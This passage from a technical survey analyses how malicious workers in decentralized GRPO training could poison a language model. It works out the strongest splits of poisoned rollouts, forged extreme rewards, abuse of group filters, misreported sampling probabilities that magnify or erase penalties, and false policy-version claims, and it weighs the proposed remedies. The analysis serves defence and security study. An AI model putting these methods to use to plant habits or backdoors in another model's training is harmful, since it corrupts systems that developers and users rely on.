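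With binary rewards, this kind of interference can change the size of an advantage but not its sign, since the mean always lies between 0 and 1. With graded rewards, it can also change the sign. *MC-GRPO* (Kim, 2026) gives the example of a rollout with a reward of 0.5 whose advantage goes from positive to negative when its group shrinks from eight rollouts to four. The paper studies chance effects in small groups rather than attacks, but a wrong sign should do similar damage in either case. When Kim reversed the signs of a random fraction of the advantages during training, accuracy fell steadily as the fraction rose, and reversing 5% of them lowered accuracy by about 4%.

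INTELLECT-2's length penalty made its rewards graded in this sense. Under the standard GRPO formula, a correct answer that lost 0.3 for length would get an advantage of −2.65 if the other seven answers in its group were correct and exactly the target length. A wrong answer grouped with seven such answers would get the same advantage.

### Why poisoned rollouts work best as half of a group

An attacker who wants to spread a phrase can submit it in several rollouts at once. More copies mean more text pushing the same way, but each copy gets a smaller advantage because the group's mean rises. If poisoned rollouts make up a fraction $p$ of the group and earn 1 while everything else earns 0, their combined pull is

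$$p \cdot \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}} = \sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

The pull peaks at 0.5, when poisoned rollouts fill half the group. The peak is quite flat. When they fill one fifth of the group, the pull is 0.4, or 80% of the maximum, and a single poisoned rollout in a group of twelve still has 55% of the maximum. Blagoev and colleagues found the same pattern by plotting the advantage for groups of 12 to 32.

Larger groups give some protection against a single selected or crafted rollout, but none against someone who controls a fixed fraction of the group. A single rollout's maximum advantage grows with the group size $G$ as $\sqrt{G-1}$, but the update divides by $G$, so the rollout's maximum weight in the update falls from 0.33 in a group of eight to 0.24 in a group of sixteen.

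In vertical generation, the attacker can always use the best split, half poisoned and half worthless, however good the honest workers are. In horizontal generation, the group also includes honest rollouts that the attacker doesn't control. If attackers hold a share $a$ of the group and always answer correctly, and honest rollouts are correct a fraction $h$ of the time, then $p = a + (1-a)h$ and the attackers' combined pull is $a\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$. At a share of 25%, this is 0.43 when every honest rollout fails, 0.19 when half succeed, and 0.07 when 90% do. The attacker's best share also rises, from 50% of the group when every honest rollout fails to 62% when half succeed.

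Blagoev and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by drawing honest rewards from a bell curve. The pull weakened as the average reward rose but was still strong at 0.4, which they consider fairly far into training on a hard task. They also think this weakening explains why most of their attacks took longer to succeed against 3-billion-parameter models than against smaller ones.

Neither arrangement is clearly safer overall. A vertical attacker with 25% of the groups has a pull of 0.5 in each, which averages 0.125 over the whole batch. By this measure, the horizontal attacker has the stronger pull until honest rollouts are correct about 73% of the time. The horizontal attacker can influence every prompt early on but loses pull as honest accuracy rises, while the vertical attacker's average pull starts smaller and does not fade. The calculation ignores the correct honest answers in the same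 groups, which lack the poisoned phrase but which the trainer also reinforces. In Blagoev and colleagues' experiments, the vertical attack held up better at low malicious shares, though they tested a different attack in each arrangement.

### One extreme reward can hide the others

If rewards have no fixed range, an attacker can also influence advantages through the standard deviation. Li, Tian and colleagues consider adding an amount $\Delta$ to one reward. The mean moves by $\Delta/G$, while the standard deviation grows roughly in proportion to $\Delta$. As $\Delta$ gets very large, the altered rollout's advantage approaches $\sqrt{G-1}$, and all the others approach $-1/\sqrt{G-1}$ regardless of their own rewards.

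If a group contains three correct answers, four wrong ones and an eighth rollout with a reward of 100, the eighth gets an advantage of 2.65. The correct answers get −0.36 and the wrong ones −0.39, so training discourages correct answers almost as much as wrong ones. In an ordinary group with binary rewards, the gap between the advantages of correct and wrong answers is at least 2.

Li, Tian and colleagues measured the effect on 5,000 saved groups of 16 rollouts, scored by a learned reward model. They shifted one reward in each group and measured how much of the difference among the other fifteen advantages remained. A shift of four standard deviations, calculated over all the saved rewards, left 14.5% of that difference, and a shift of sixteen left 3.6%. These shifts are very large, since rewards within a typical group vary only about a seventh as much as rewards overall. The team recalculated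 advantages without training a model on them, so the test measures how much signal disappears but not how losing it affects a policy.

A rule that returns only 0 or 1 cannot produce such an outlier. An attacker would need either a way to forge reward values or a reward model that sometimes gives extreme scores on its own.

### Phantom advantages

A milder version of this masking is useful in normal training. When a reward combines correctness with something minor such as length, the full point for a right answer outweighs the small differences in length. If no answer in the group is right, dividing by the standard deviation scales those differences up to the usual size of an advantage. In a group of two, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes, normalization keeps only the sign of the difference, so scores of 0.51 and 0.50 produce the same advantages as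 1 and 0.

Yu (2026), in *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical*, calls the inflated values "phantom advantages" and shows that they can ruin a training run. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, minus a length penalty that rose to 0.3 at 512 characters, so the shortest failed answer scored best among the failures. In Yu's example, the rewards in a group of failed answers range from −0.30 to −0.05, with a standard deviation of about 0.09. Normalization turns these into advantages from roughly −1.4 to +1.4, as large as those in a group with some correct answers.

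Many trainers throw out groups whose rewards are all the same. DAPO, a widely used variant of GRPO, does this and generates more groups to refill the batch. The software Yu used lets the user choose which number the filter compares. He trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on grade-school math with each of two choices, changing nothing else.

| | Filter compares total score | Filter compares correctness |
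|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before training | 0.716 | 0.714 |
| Accuracy after 40 steps | 0.160 | 0.763 |
| Average answer length, first to last step | 266 to 14 tokens | 271 to 310 tokens |
| Steps that needed more groups | 0 of 40 | 29 of 40 |

Failed answers nearly always had slightly different total scores, so groups in which every answer failed passed the filter and taught the model to give up quickly. DAPO's published recipe compares correctness, so it isn't affected. The table reports one run per setting, but a similar comparison with four runs per setting gave 0.040 and 0.754, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

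Yu was not considering an attacker, but the same arithmetic would let a worker steer the policy without solving any problems, as long as the reward has a minor component the worker can influence. Four wrong answers that score −0.10 and four that score −0.11 get advantages of +1 and −1, the same as four right answers and four wrong ones would. Training therefore fully reinforces any text the first four share.

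Some minor components do not cause a collapse. When Yu instead rewarded the longest failures, or failures in the correct format, final accuracy stayed between 0.736 and 0.769, with one run per case. An attacker who wants to plant a habit would prefer this kind of component because the habit would not show in the accuracy curve. INTELLECT-2's length penalty may belong in this category, because it rewarded hitting a target length rather than simply being short.

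### Deciding which groups count

Filtering out uniform groups also distorts the baseline. Suppose the policy solves a problem 5% of the time. Any group of eight that survives the filter contains at least one correct answer, so its mean is at least 0.125, more than double the true rate. The average over surviving groups is about 0.149. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* that the mean of surviving groups is too high on average for problems the policy solves less than half the time and too low for easier ones. Correct answers to hard problems therefore get too little credit, and wrong answers to easy problems get too little penalty. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't remove the bias, because the filter also changes the standard deviation.

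Yang and colleagues say that the bias is conditional, appearing only when the surviving groups are considered alone. A uniform group would have contributed nothing to the update anyway. If workers are honest and the trainer refills the batch from the same pool of problems, the average update keeps its direction and only gets larger. The filter matters more for security when one participant can influence which groups survive.

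In horizontal generation, a single rollout can determine whether a group is kept. If the other seven answers in a group of eight are all wrong, the group is discarded unless the eighth is right, in which case that answer gets the full advantage of 2.65. If the other seven are all right, an attacker can keep the group by deliberately answering wrong. That answer gets −2.65, which discourages whatever text it contains. How often this is possible depends on difficulty. Seven honest answers are all right or all wrong about 70% of the time when the policy's accuracy is 5%, 48% when it is 90%, and less than 2% when it is 50%.

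A vertical attacker also gains by making sure that none of its groups is uniform, which honest workers can't do. *From Absolute to Relative* (Niu, He et al., 2026) reports that the share of prompts with mixed results fell below 40% late in one training run. If 40% of honest groups are mixed and all of the attacker's are, an attacker who submits 10% of the groups supplies about 22% of those the trainer uses. The attacker could also keep a problem out of training by returning only uniform groups for it, at least until the system assigns the problem to someone else.

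grail-v0 goes further and ranks the groups that survive. According to Templar Research, the ranking combines reward per token with the variance of advantages inside the group, and the trainer keeps only the top fraction. It applies GFPO's method of filtering answers to whole groups. Shrivastava and colleagues describe GFPO's selection as implicit reward shaping, and the same description fits here, except that outside miners decide what goes into the groups.

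Templar Research doesn't give the formula, but its components suggest which groups would rank well. Variance can only separate mixed groups with binary rewards if the trainer measures it before dividing by the standard deviation, because afterward it is exactly 1 for all of them. Before division, it is $p(1-p)$, which is highest when half the answers are correct. Reward per token favors short correct answers. A group of four brief successes and four failures would therefore do well on variance and fairly well on reward per token. Poisoned rollouts also have the most influence in a group with this composition. Miners could assemble such a group just by withholding rollouts.

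In grail-v0, miners produce three to four times as many rollouts as the trainer uses. If 5% of the groups came from an attacker and all of them were selected, they would make up 15% to 20% of the training data. No one has reported a miner doing this. The trainer prefers established miners, but that would not stop an attacker who waited to become established.

### What the proposed remedies leave open

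Researchers have proposed many changes to the advantage formula, mostly to make ordinary training more stable. The simplest is to stop dividing by the standard deviation, an approach known as Dr. GRPO. Another is to compare each rollout's reward with the average reward of the others. The table shows the advantage that a correct answer in a group of eight gets under each rule.

| Correct answers | Standard GRPO | No division | Leave-one-out, no division |
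|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.73 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 1.29 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.57 |

Without division by the standard deviation, a lone success in a group of eight counts 1.75 times as much as a success in an evenly split group, compared with 2.65 times under standard GRPO. The combined influence of the poisoned rollouts becomes $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is their share of the group. Influence is still greatest when half the group is poisoned, but poisoning one fifth now gives 64% of the maximum instead of 80%.

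The evidence against phantom advantages is better. With the division switched off, Yu's 1.5-billion-parameter model ended at 0.718 without the filter on total score and 0.747 with it. On a harder math dataset, a 7-billion-parameter model that had fallen to zero both with and without the filter reached 0.675 without it and 0.639 with it once the division was off. Each figure comes from one run, but the pattern held at both model sizes.

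Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the manual for a popular training library, explains that dropping the division makes the size of an update depend directly on the scale of the rewards. A forged reward of 100 would no longer hide the differences among the other rollouts, but its own advantage would be close to 88 in a group of eight, where standard GRPO would have capped it at 2.65. The change is therefore safe only if something else limits the rewards.

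As a compromise, *TRiMS* divides by the standard deviation of rewards across the whole batch. If half the answers in the batch are correct, a lone success in a group of eight gets an advantage of 1.75, while a group whose rewards barely differ gets advantages near zero. But all groups then share one denominator, so a single extreme reward could shrink the advantages for every prompt in the batch.

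Using a leave-one-out baseline doesn't change the attacker's best strategy. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that the resulting advantage equals the one computed without dividing by the standard deviation, multiplied by $G/(G-1)$, which is 8/7 here. This factor is the same for every rollout in the group, so their relative weights don't change.

Kim replaces the mean with the median, which a few unusual rewards can't move far, and replaces the standard deviation with the median distance from the median. This helped most in very small groups. With two rollouts per prompt, a 1.7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on grade-school math rose from 78.9% to 83.5%, but with eight rollouts the difference was negligible. Strictly binary rewards cause a problem for this method, because the median is then the majority's score and the majority gets no training signal. If four of nine answers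 are correct, the trainer reinforces those four and ignores the rest. If five are correct, it ignores those five and penalizes the rest. A single submission can therefore change whether the trainer reinforces correct answers or penalizes wrong ones. The median distance is also zero in both cases, so the size of the advantages depends on a small constant added only to prevent division by zero.

A robust center doesn't solve the problem of extreme rewards either. In Li, Tian and colleagues' test with a shift of sixteen standard deviations, changing the center alone preserved 3.5% of the differences among the untouched rollouts, no better than standard GRPO, because the outlier still inflated the scale. Passing each reward's distance from the center through a curve that levels off preserved 52%. A training method that combines this idea with a change to how the trainer handles token probabilities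 beat its baseline in all 20 math comparisons, but none included an attacker.

Their robust center splits the group into blocks, and its strongest guarantee needs at least nine rollouts, in three blocks of three, to tolerate one bad block and one bad reward in each of the others. More importantly, it protects against unusual reward values. For rewards with a fixed range, the team suggests setting the curve's limit above that range so that honest scores hardly change. The rewards in a half-poisoned group of ordinary 0s and 1s would also hardly change. Blagoev and colleagues considered discarding rollouts with unusual rewards but rejected the idea because, early in training, a rare high score is often an honest success that the model needs to learn from.

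Other proposals tie the advantage to correctness. *CoRPO* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) addresses the case where a failed answer gets a positive advantage because the rest of its group did worse. It keeps the baseline from falling below the lowest reward that counts as correct, so a failed answer never gets a positive advantage. This would stop an attacker from getting a bad answer reinforced by surrounding it with worse ones. However, a group in which every answer fails now pushes the policy away from all of them. Unless the trainer filters out such groups, a worker could suppress a phrase by putting it only in wrong answers.

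Niu and colleagues turn rewards into ranks, which keeps them within fixed limits. They also cap how much a trainer can penalize a correct answer or reinforce a wrong one. They aim partly to get a training signal from uniform groups by ranking the answers in them, so they must rely on the cap on reinforcing wrong answers to prevent phantom advantages. The cap on penalizing correct answers protects an honest solution that ranks low in a strong group, but it equally protects a poisoned solution whose final answer is correct.

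## Misreported sampling probabilities

Many trainers multiply a rollout's group-based advantage by the ratio of each token's probability under the current policy to its probability when the worker sampled it. If the trainer gets the sampling probability from the worker, the worker can change how much a rollout counts by reporting a false value, even if the rollout's text and reward are genuine. No one appears to have published an attack that does this, and the attacks that Blagoev and colleagues tested work through the text of rollouts. The effects of a false report must therefore be derived from the training formulas, and the available measurements come from studies of accidental errors.

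### Why old rollouts need a correction

Suppose the policy that generated a rollout gave one of its tokens a probability of 0.25, and the current policy gives it 0.5. The old policy chose this token half as often as the current policy would, so the trainer should count each occurrence twice. This factor of two is the *importance ratio*:

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})}{\mu(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})}$$

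Here $\pi_\theta$ is the current policy and $\mu$ is the *behavior policy*, the older version that actually generated the rollout. The ratio corrects for $\mu$'s choice of each token but not for the text before it, which $\mu$ also generated.

The trainer can easily compute the numerator. The denominator is harder, partly because the trainer may no longer have the version that generated the rollout, as Guan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Missing Old Logits in Asynchronous Agentic RL*, point out. The worker and the trainer also run different software. Rounding and other numerical details differ between the two programs, so they give the same token slightly different probabilities even with identical weights. *PR2* (2026) separates these two causes:

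$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_t)}{\mu(o_t)} \times \frac{\pi_\theta(o_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_t)}$$

The new term, $\pi_{\text{old}}$, is the token's probability as computed by the trainer's software with the old weights. The first factor measures the difference between the two programs, and the second measures how far the policy has moved since the worker sampled the token.

Only the worker's machine has the exact sampling probability it used. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) notes that a trainer needs this number from the generating software whether it corrects each token separately or the response as a whole. A company using its own cluster only has to record the number, but in an open network it comes from an unknown party.

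### What a false probability does to the update

Suppose the behavior policy and the current policy both give a token a probability of 0.5, so the correct ratio is 1. If the worker reports 0.005 instead, the ratio becomes 0.5/0.005 = 100. Overstating the probability has less effect, because a probability can't exceed 1 and so the ratio can't fall below 0.5.

GRPO limits the effect of large ratios with a clipped objective that it takes from PPO. For each token, the trainer maximizes

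$$\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A},\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}\big)$$

where "clip" moves any ratio outside the range to the nearest limit. INTELLECT-2 used $\varepsilon = 0.2$, so its range was 0.8 to 1.2. If the minimum is the first term, the token enters the update with weight $\rho_t \hat{A}$. If the minimum is a ratio held at its limit, small changes to the policy don't affect it, and the token has no effect on the update.

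| Advantage | Ratio | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Token's weight in the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 100 | 100 | 1.2 | 0 |
| +1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| −1 | 100 | −100 | −1.2 | −100 |
| −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.8 | 0 |

Inflating the ratio therefore lets a worker raise the weight of a good rollout to just under 1.2 at most, and a higher ratio removes the reinforcement altogether. But the same false report multiplies the penalty on a bad rollout by 100.

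This asymmetry makes sense when workers report their sampling probabilities accurately. A high ratio on a bad token then means that the policy has become more likely to write it since the worker sampled it, and the penalty moves the policy back. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Stale but Stable*, call such corrections "pull-back" updates. Their method tightens the clipping range for tokens with unusually large ratios but exempts these updates, so it would not reduce the weight of −100. When a misreported probability inflates the ratio, the penalty pushes the policy away from a token whose probability had not risen.

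A few such tokens could dominate training. If all penalized tokens had the same advantage, and 1% had a ratio of 100 while the rest had a ratio of about 1, that 1% would outweigh the other 99%. INTELLECT-2 also capped the overall size of each update, but such a cap shrinks every token's contribution by the same factor, so their proportions stay the same.

False probabilities would also give a worker control over individual tokens, even though all the tokens in a response share one advantage. Suppose a group's four correct and four wrong answers all contain the same phrase, so its reinforcement and penalties would normally cancel out. If the worker overstates the phrase's probabilities in the wrong answers until the ratios fall below 0.8, the penalties disappear and the reinforcement remains. A worker that could only withhold rollouts would have to find wrong answers without the phrase. Overstating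 probabilities works only for tokens that have a probability below 0.8 under the current policy.

### INTELLECT-2's second bound

Jaghouar and colleagues ran into the unlimited penalty by accident. Large ratios on rollouts with negative advantages caused sudden spikes in the loss and the gradient, and some models collapsed, especially larger ones. The team added a second bound, $\delta$, to the objective:

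$$\min\big(\min(\rho_t, \delta)\,\hat{A},\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}\big)$$

INTELLECT-2 used $\delta = 4$. With an advantage of −1 and a ratio of 100, the two terms are −4 and −1.2. The minimum is −4, a constant with zero gradient, so the bound removes the token from the update instead of reducing its weight from −100 to −4. A ratio just below 4 still gets its full weight, so a worker trying to magnify the penalty on a token with a probability of 0.5 would do best to report slightly more than 0.125. The bound doesn't change updates for positive advantages, because ordinary clipping already stops reinforcement at ratios above 1.2.

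The team reports that the change made training much more stable. In a system that relied on reported probabilities, it would also limit the magnification of penalties, which was previously unbounded, to fourfold. But it would make penalties easier to erase. A worker could erase the penalty on any token, including one with a probability above 0.8, by reporting less than a quarter of the current policy's probability. INTELLECT-2's own workers couldn't magnify or erase penalties this way, because the trainer computed the probabilities itself.

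### Truncated, masked and averaged ratios

Other trainers handle the difference between the two programs separately, by multiplying the clipped objective by a correction weight based on the first factor in *PR2*'s equation. Truncated importance sampling caps this weight at a fixed value. IcePop *masks* the token by setting the weight to zero if the ratio leaves a fixed interval. KPop masks a token if the KL divergence between the two programs' probabilities is too large.

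*Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) caps each token's weight at $1 + \lambda(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability the trainer's software gives the token and $\lambda$ is a setting. With $\lambda = 1$, the cap is 1.5 when $p = 0.5$ and 1.01 when $p = 0.99$. The table shows what each rule does with the false report of 0.005, assuming the policy hasn't changed since the worker sampled the token.

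| Rule | Weight at advantage +1 | Weight at advantage −1 |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 100 | −100 |
| Ordinary clipping | 0 | −100 |
| Clipping with a second bound of 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Truncation, with a cap of 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Cap of $1 + \lambda(1-p)$, with $\lambda = 1$ | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| Masking outside a fixed interval | 0 | 0 |

Truncation greatly reduces the magnified penalty but allows a small boost to good rollouts, which ordinary clipping does not. The correction weight is outside the clipped objective, so it multiplies reinforcement as well as penalties. Masking prevents both kinds of magnification but lets a worker remove any token's influence by reporting an implausible probability for it.

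The rules exist because exact ratios are too noisy. Yu, Zhao and colleagues measured this in a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks. Small numerical differences can make the two programs choose different subnetworks, which makes some ratios very large. With exact correction, their bound on the gradient's error was more than twenty times as large as with no correction. Their variable cap had the best average accuracy of the methods tested on three such models. It does not change ratios below 1, because raising them reduced accuracy. A worker could therefore still reduce a token's weight by overstating its probability.

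Truncation also helped with old rollouts in Yang, Shi and colleagues' experiments. They trained a 30-billion-parameter model and sent new weights to the generating machines only after every eighth update. Training eventually collapsed without truncation but not with it. The best scores on AIME 2024 changed little. With truncation, the score rose from 30.2% to 31.5% for GRPO and fell from 31.5% to 31.2% for a variant called Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO).

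GSPO uses one ratio for a whole response of $T$ tokens, averaged over its length:

$$\rho_{\text{seq}} = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \log \rho_t\Big)$$

If one token in a 1,000-token response has a false ratio of 100 and the rest have a ratio of 1, the response's ratio is only 1.0046, so the penalty on a bad response would grow by less than half a percent. To increase the penalty much more, the worker would have to understate probabilities throughout the response.

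However, GSPO's clipping range is correspondingly narrow. Li, Tian and colleagues used 0.9997 to 1.0004, so a ratio of 1.0046 would remove all reinforcement from a correct response. A response with one false ratio of 100 would need more than about 11,500 tokens to stay within this range. Some other sequence-level methods multiply the token ratios together instead of averaging them, so a single false ratio of 100 makes the whole response's ratio 100 times too large before any cap or mask applies.

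Li, Tian and colleagues ran the experiment closest to a forgery test. They took 3,072 responses from one saved training step and altered the recorded log-ratios without retraining the model. Raising one token's log-ratio by 16 standard deviations changed a response's average log-ratio by only about 0.0011, but it moved 22.5% of responses across a clipping boundary, which switches their effect on the update on or off. Raising the log-ratios of a fifth of the tokens by eight standard deviations moved 47.6% of responses across a boundary. The team's more robust averaging method reduced the first figure to 19.4% but left the second about the same, at 48.0%.

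*FlashREINFORCE* (Hu, Zhang et al., 2026) instead leaves individual ratios unclipped and discards a whole rollout if its probabilities have changed too much on average. At the paper's strictest threshold, a rollout of more than about 660 tokens could include the example's false report and still pass, as long as the other probabilities matched. The misreported token would then count 100 times as much as it should, whether the rollout was good or bad. The check works well for its intended purpose, controlling accidental drift. In one comparison, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 33.7% on two AIME competitions with the check and 30.6% without it.

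### Recorded or recomputed probabilities

INTELLECT-2's trainer computed the probabilities in the ratio's denominator itself, so workers could not misreport them. But it computed them with the policy from the start of the current step, while the rollouts came from a version at least two steps older. In the first of the step's eight updates, every ratio was therefore 1, no matter how the policy had changed since the worker sampled the rollout.

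Several papers from 2026 favor the recorded probabilities. Hu and colleagues store them with each rollout, because recomputing them later on different software may give different values. In the most direct comparison, *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026), Zhong, Ling and colleagues built VeXact, a generation program whose probabilities match the trainer's exactly, and compared it with vLLM, a widely used program whose probabilities do not.

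The team first used a simple training method with one update per batch and no clipping. A 30-billion-parameter model's training reward peaked at 0.574 and then fell to 0.255 with vLLM, but reached 0.753 with VeXact. They then trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with GRPO, using either recomputed or recorded denominators.

| Generation program and denominator | Training reward |
|---|---|
| VeXact, where both values are the same | Stayed around 0.93 |
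| vLLM, recomputed by the trainer | Fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 in 650 steps, partly recovered, then fell to nearly zero after step 1,665 |
| vLLM, recorded during generation | Fell to about 0.4 |

The two programs' probabilities differed little on average, but for the worst tokens they differed by a factor of about 2.7. Zhong and colleagues found that recomputed denominators skewed the updates differently for positive and negative advantages. Recorded denominators avoid this error, but the trainer still calculates policy updates with its own software, and these don't always have the intended effect on the generation software's probabilities. In a separate check of the first ten steps, 17.3% of token probabilities moved in the wrong direction given their advantage, compared with none when using VeXact.

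Using the recorded probabilities did less damage here than using the recomputed ones, but neither was good enough alone. The best remedy multiplied the recomputed ratio by a truncated correction based on the recorded probability, and discarded responses where the two sets of probabilities differed too much. Training then stayed close to the VeXact run. In an open network, this remedy would again depend on the worker reporting honestly. Using VeXact everywhere would avoid the problem, but that is probably impractical when volunteers have many kinds of hardware.

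A trainer can rely less on the worker by keeping old versions of the policy. Guan and colleagues tested this on agent tasks, in which a model uses tools over many steps. Keeping old versions raised a 30-billion-parameter model's scores on five sets of tasks by 0.25 to 16 percentage points, compared with using whichever newer version was available. It also needed 76 gigabytes of extra memory and 150 seconds of extra time. A running average of recent weights came close to the same scores with 15 gigabytes and 34 seconds.

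Stored policy versions would also help against false reports. The trainer could compute the effect of the policy's age itself and rely on the worker only for the difference between the two programs. This difference should be small, so the trainer could mask any token whose ratio is far from 1. Guan and colleagues tested a limit as tight as 1.003, which would exclude a false ratio of 100 but still let the worker delete tokens. Large ratios don't prove cheating, though. *Deconstructing Off-Policy Ratios* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) shows that tiny differences in probability produce large ratios for very unlikely tokens. If one program gives 0.001 and the other 0.0001, the ratio is 10.

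grail-v0 relies on its validators' spot checks of reported probabilities. Another option is a training method that needs no sampling probabilities. *Delightful Policy Gradient under Distributed Friction* (2026) tests one in a simulation where the generating machine's probabilities are deliberately distorted. At a moderate distortion its error was below 1%, while the other methods stayed above 30% despite receiving the exact sampling probabilities. For small distortions, the other methods had the same error as with no distortion at all, so much of the gap probably reflects slower learning. The simulation also doesn't reproduce the errors of any real generation software.

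### False claims about the policy version

If the trainer recomputes probabilities with stored versions of the policy, it needs to identify which version generated each rollout. A worker that lies about the version can only choose among the denominators that the stored versions produce. Suppose a token had a probability of 0.2 when the worker sampled it and has 0.5 now. The correct ratio is 2.5, so in a good rollout ordinary clipping removes any reinforcement. If the worker claims to have used the current version, the ratio becomes 1 and the token is reinforced at full weight. In a bad rollout, the same lie reduces the weight of the penalty from 2.5 to 1. The effect depends on how much the policy changed between versions, which is usually not much over a few steps.

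A worker might make this claim to save effort, since it could skip downloading new weights or resubmit old rollouts as new. In INTELLECT-2, the claimed version affected only whether a rollout was accepted, not the ratio. The relay servers kept the last five versions of the weights, and the system generally rejected rollouts from outdated versions.

Some systems load new weights during a rollout, so a long rollout can include text from several versions of the policy. Zhao and colleagues point out that such a rollout has no single behavior policy to recover. They also found that the ratios and the *entropy*, a measure of how uncertain the policy is about the next token, jump where the weights change. A worker could blame false probabilities on a weight change unless the trainer had a record of when the weights changed.

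Their method for training on these rollouts accepts larger deviations where the entropy is high. It keeps a token only if

$$|\log \rho_t| \le \sqrt{\tau\,(H_t + \epsilon)}$$

where $H_t$ is the entropy that the generating software recorded, and $\tau$ and $\epsilon$ are settings. The method trained stably on rollouts up to 30 versions old. In an open network, however, the entropy would be another number that the worker reports, and overstating it fourfold would allow deviations almost twice as large.

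## False rewards and altered environments

A worker can also lie about a rollout's reward, or about what happened while the model was working. Researchers studied both kinds of tampering before GRPO existed, mostly on small problems such as grid worlds and simulated robots, and proved how much an attacker must change to make an agent learn a chosen policy. Their proofs don't cover language models trained with GRPO, but they help explain which kinds of tampering work and what limits them.

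### The smallest change that works

Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between action A, worth 1.0, and action B, worth 0.8. An attacker wants B to appear better by 0.1. Since A is ahead by 0.2, the changes to the two rewards must add up to at least 0.3. The attacker could lower A to 0.7, raise B to 1.1, or lower A to 0.85 and raise B to 0.95. Splitting the change equally keeps the largest single change as small as possible.

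If the agent learns during the attack, lowering the reward for A requires much less total change than raising the reward for B, because the agent soon stops choosing A. For example, if the agent tries A 100 times in 10,000 choices, lowering A's reward by 0.3 each time adds up to a change of 30. Raising B's reward by 0.3 on each of the other 9,900 choices adds up to 2,970.

In longer tasks, an action also affects later rewards. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows the attacker's target policy $\pi^\dagger$ from then on. A reward $n$ steps ahead counts only $\gamma^n$ as much as an immediate one, where the discount $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. The attacker replaces the true rewards $r$ with false ones $\hat r$ and solves

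$$\min_{\hat r} \|\hat r - r\| \quad \text{so that} \quad \hat Q(s, \pi^\dagger(s)) \ge \hat Q(s,a) + \varepsilon \ \text{ for every state } s \text{ and every } a \ne \pi^\dagger(s)$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the required lead. Choosing between A and B is the simplest case, with one state, $\gamma = 0$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

Under GRPO, the attacker would need almost no lead in reward, because normalization magnifies even tiny differences. If half of a group chose A and half chose B, any combined change above 0.2 would completely reverse the update.

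### Rewards in stored data and during learning

Ma, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control*, studied an agent that learns from a fixed data set. The agent estimates each action's reward and where the action leads, then computes the best policy. The attacker sees all the data, knows how the agent learns, and edits only the recorded rewards. They proved that if there are finitely many states and actions and every state-action pair appears in the data, the attacker can make the agent learn any target policy.

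They also bounded the cost. Let $D$ be the most that the target action falls short of the best alternative in any state, plus the required lead. If the attacker keeps the largest single edit as small as possible, that edit satisfies

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1-\gamma)\,D \;\le\; \max|\hat r - r| \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}(1+\gamma)\,D$$

For A and B, $D = 0.3$ and both sides equal 0.15. With $\gamma = 0.9$ the limits are $0.05D$ and $0.95D$, so the bound is much less precise for long tasks.

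The attacks in the team's experiments needed only small edits to the rewards. In one experiment, an agent learned to drive a simulated vehicle from 400 recorded steps, and the attacker moved its destination by one unit. The edits had a total size of 0.73 (the square root of the sum of their squares), compared with 112.94 for the original rewards.

*Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) considers an attacker who can change each reward by at most $\Delta$ during learning. In one example, a chatbot learns from users' reactions, and a hostile user can answer a friendly message angrily. The agent uses Q-learning, which updates its estimates of $Q$ after every step. The attacker knows the environment and sees the agent's current estimates.

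Reward changes of at most $\Delta$ can eventually shift an estimate by no more than $\Delta/(1-\gamma)$. If $\Delta$ is below $(1-\gamma)/2$ times the smallest gap between the best and second-best action in any state, the agent still learns the correct policy. If $\Delta$ is above $(1+\gamma)/2$ times the largest gap the attacker has to overcome, the attack is guaranteed to be possible. For A and B, both thresholds are 0.1. As a defense, the team suggests designing rewards with large gaps between good and bad actions.

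The thresholds can be far apart in longer tasks. In a five-state example where the attacker wanted the agent to walk away from its goal and into a wall, the agent was safe if $\Delta$ was below 0.0069, and the attack was certain to be possible if $\Delta$ was above 0.132. With $\Delta = 0.2$, the agent disagreed with the target policy for about 9,430 of 100,000 steps under an attack that ignored its current estimates. With $\Delta = 1$, an attack that adapted to those estimates reduced this to about 30 steps. Part of the improvement came from the higher $\Delta$, since adapting gave no advantage at $\Delta = 0.1$.

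The number of steps needed by an attack that doesn't adapt can grow exponentially with the number of states. Zhang and colleagues proved that in grid worlds an adaptive attack needs only polynomially many steps if it targets few states and can make large enough changes. A rollout worker is in a similar position to the adaptive attacker because it downloads the current policy before generating rollouts.

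Attackers may not need this much information. *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Zeng and Singh, 2022) assumes an attacker who knows neither the learning algorithm nor how the environment works. Their attacks changed rewards in a small fraction of training steps and led agents trained with PPO and other algorithms to learn poor policies in simulated control and robotics tasks.

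### Changing where actions lead, or which action happens

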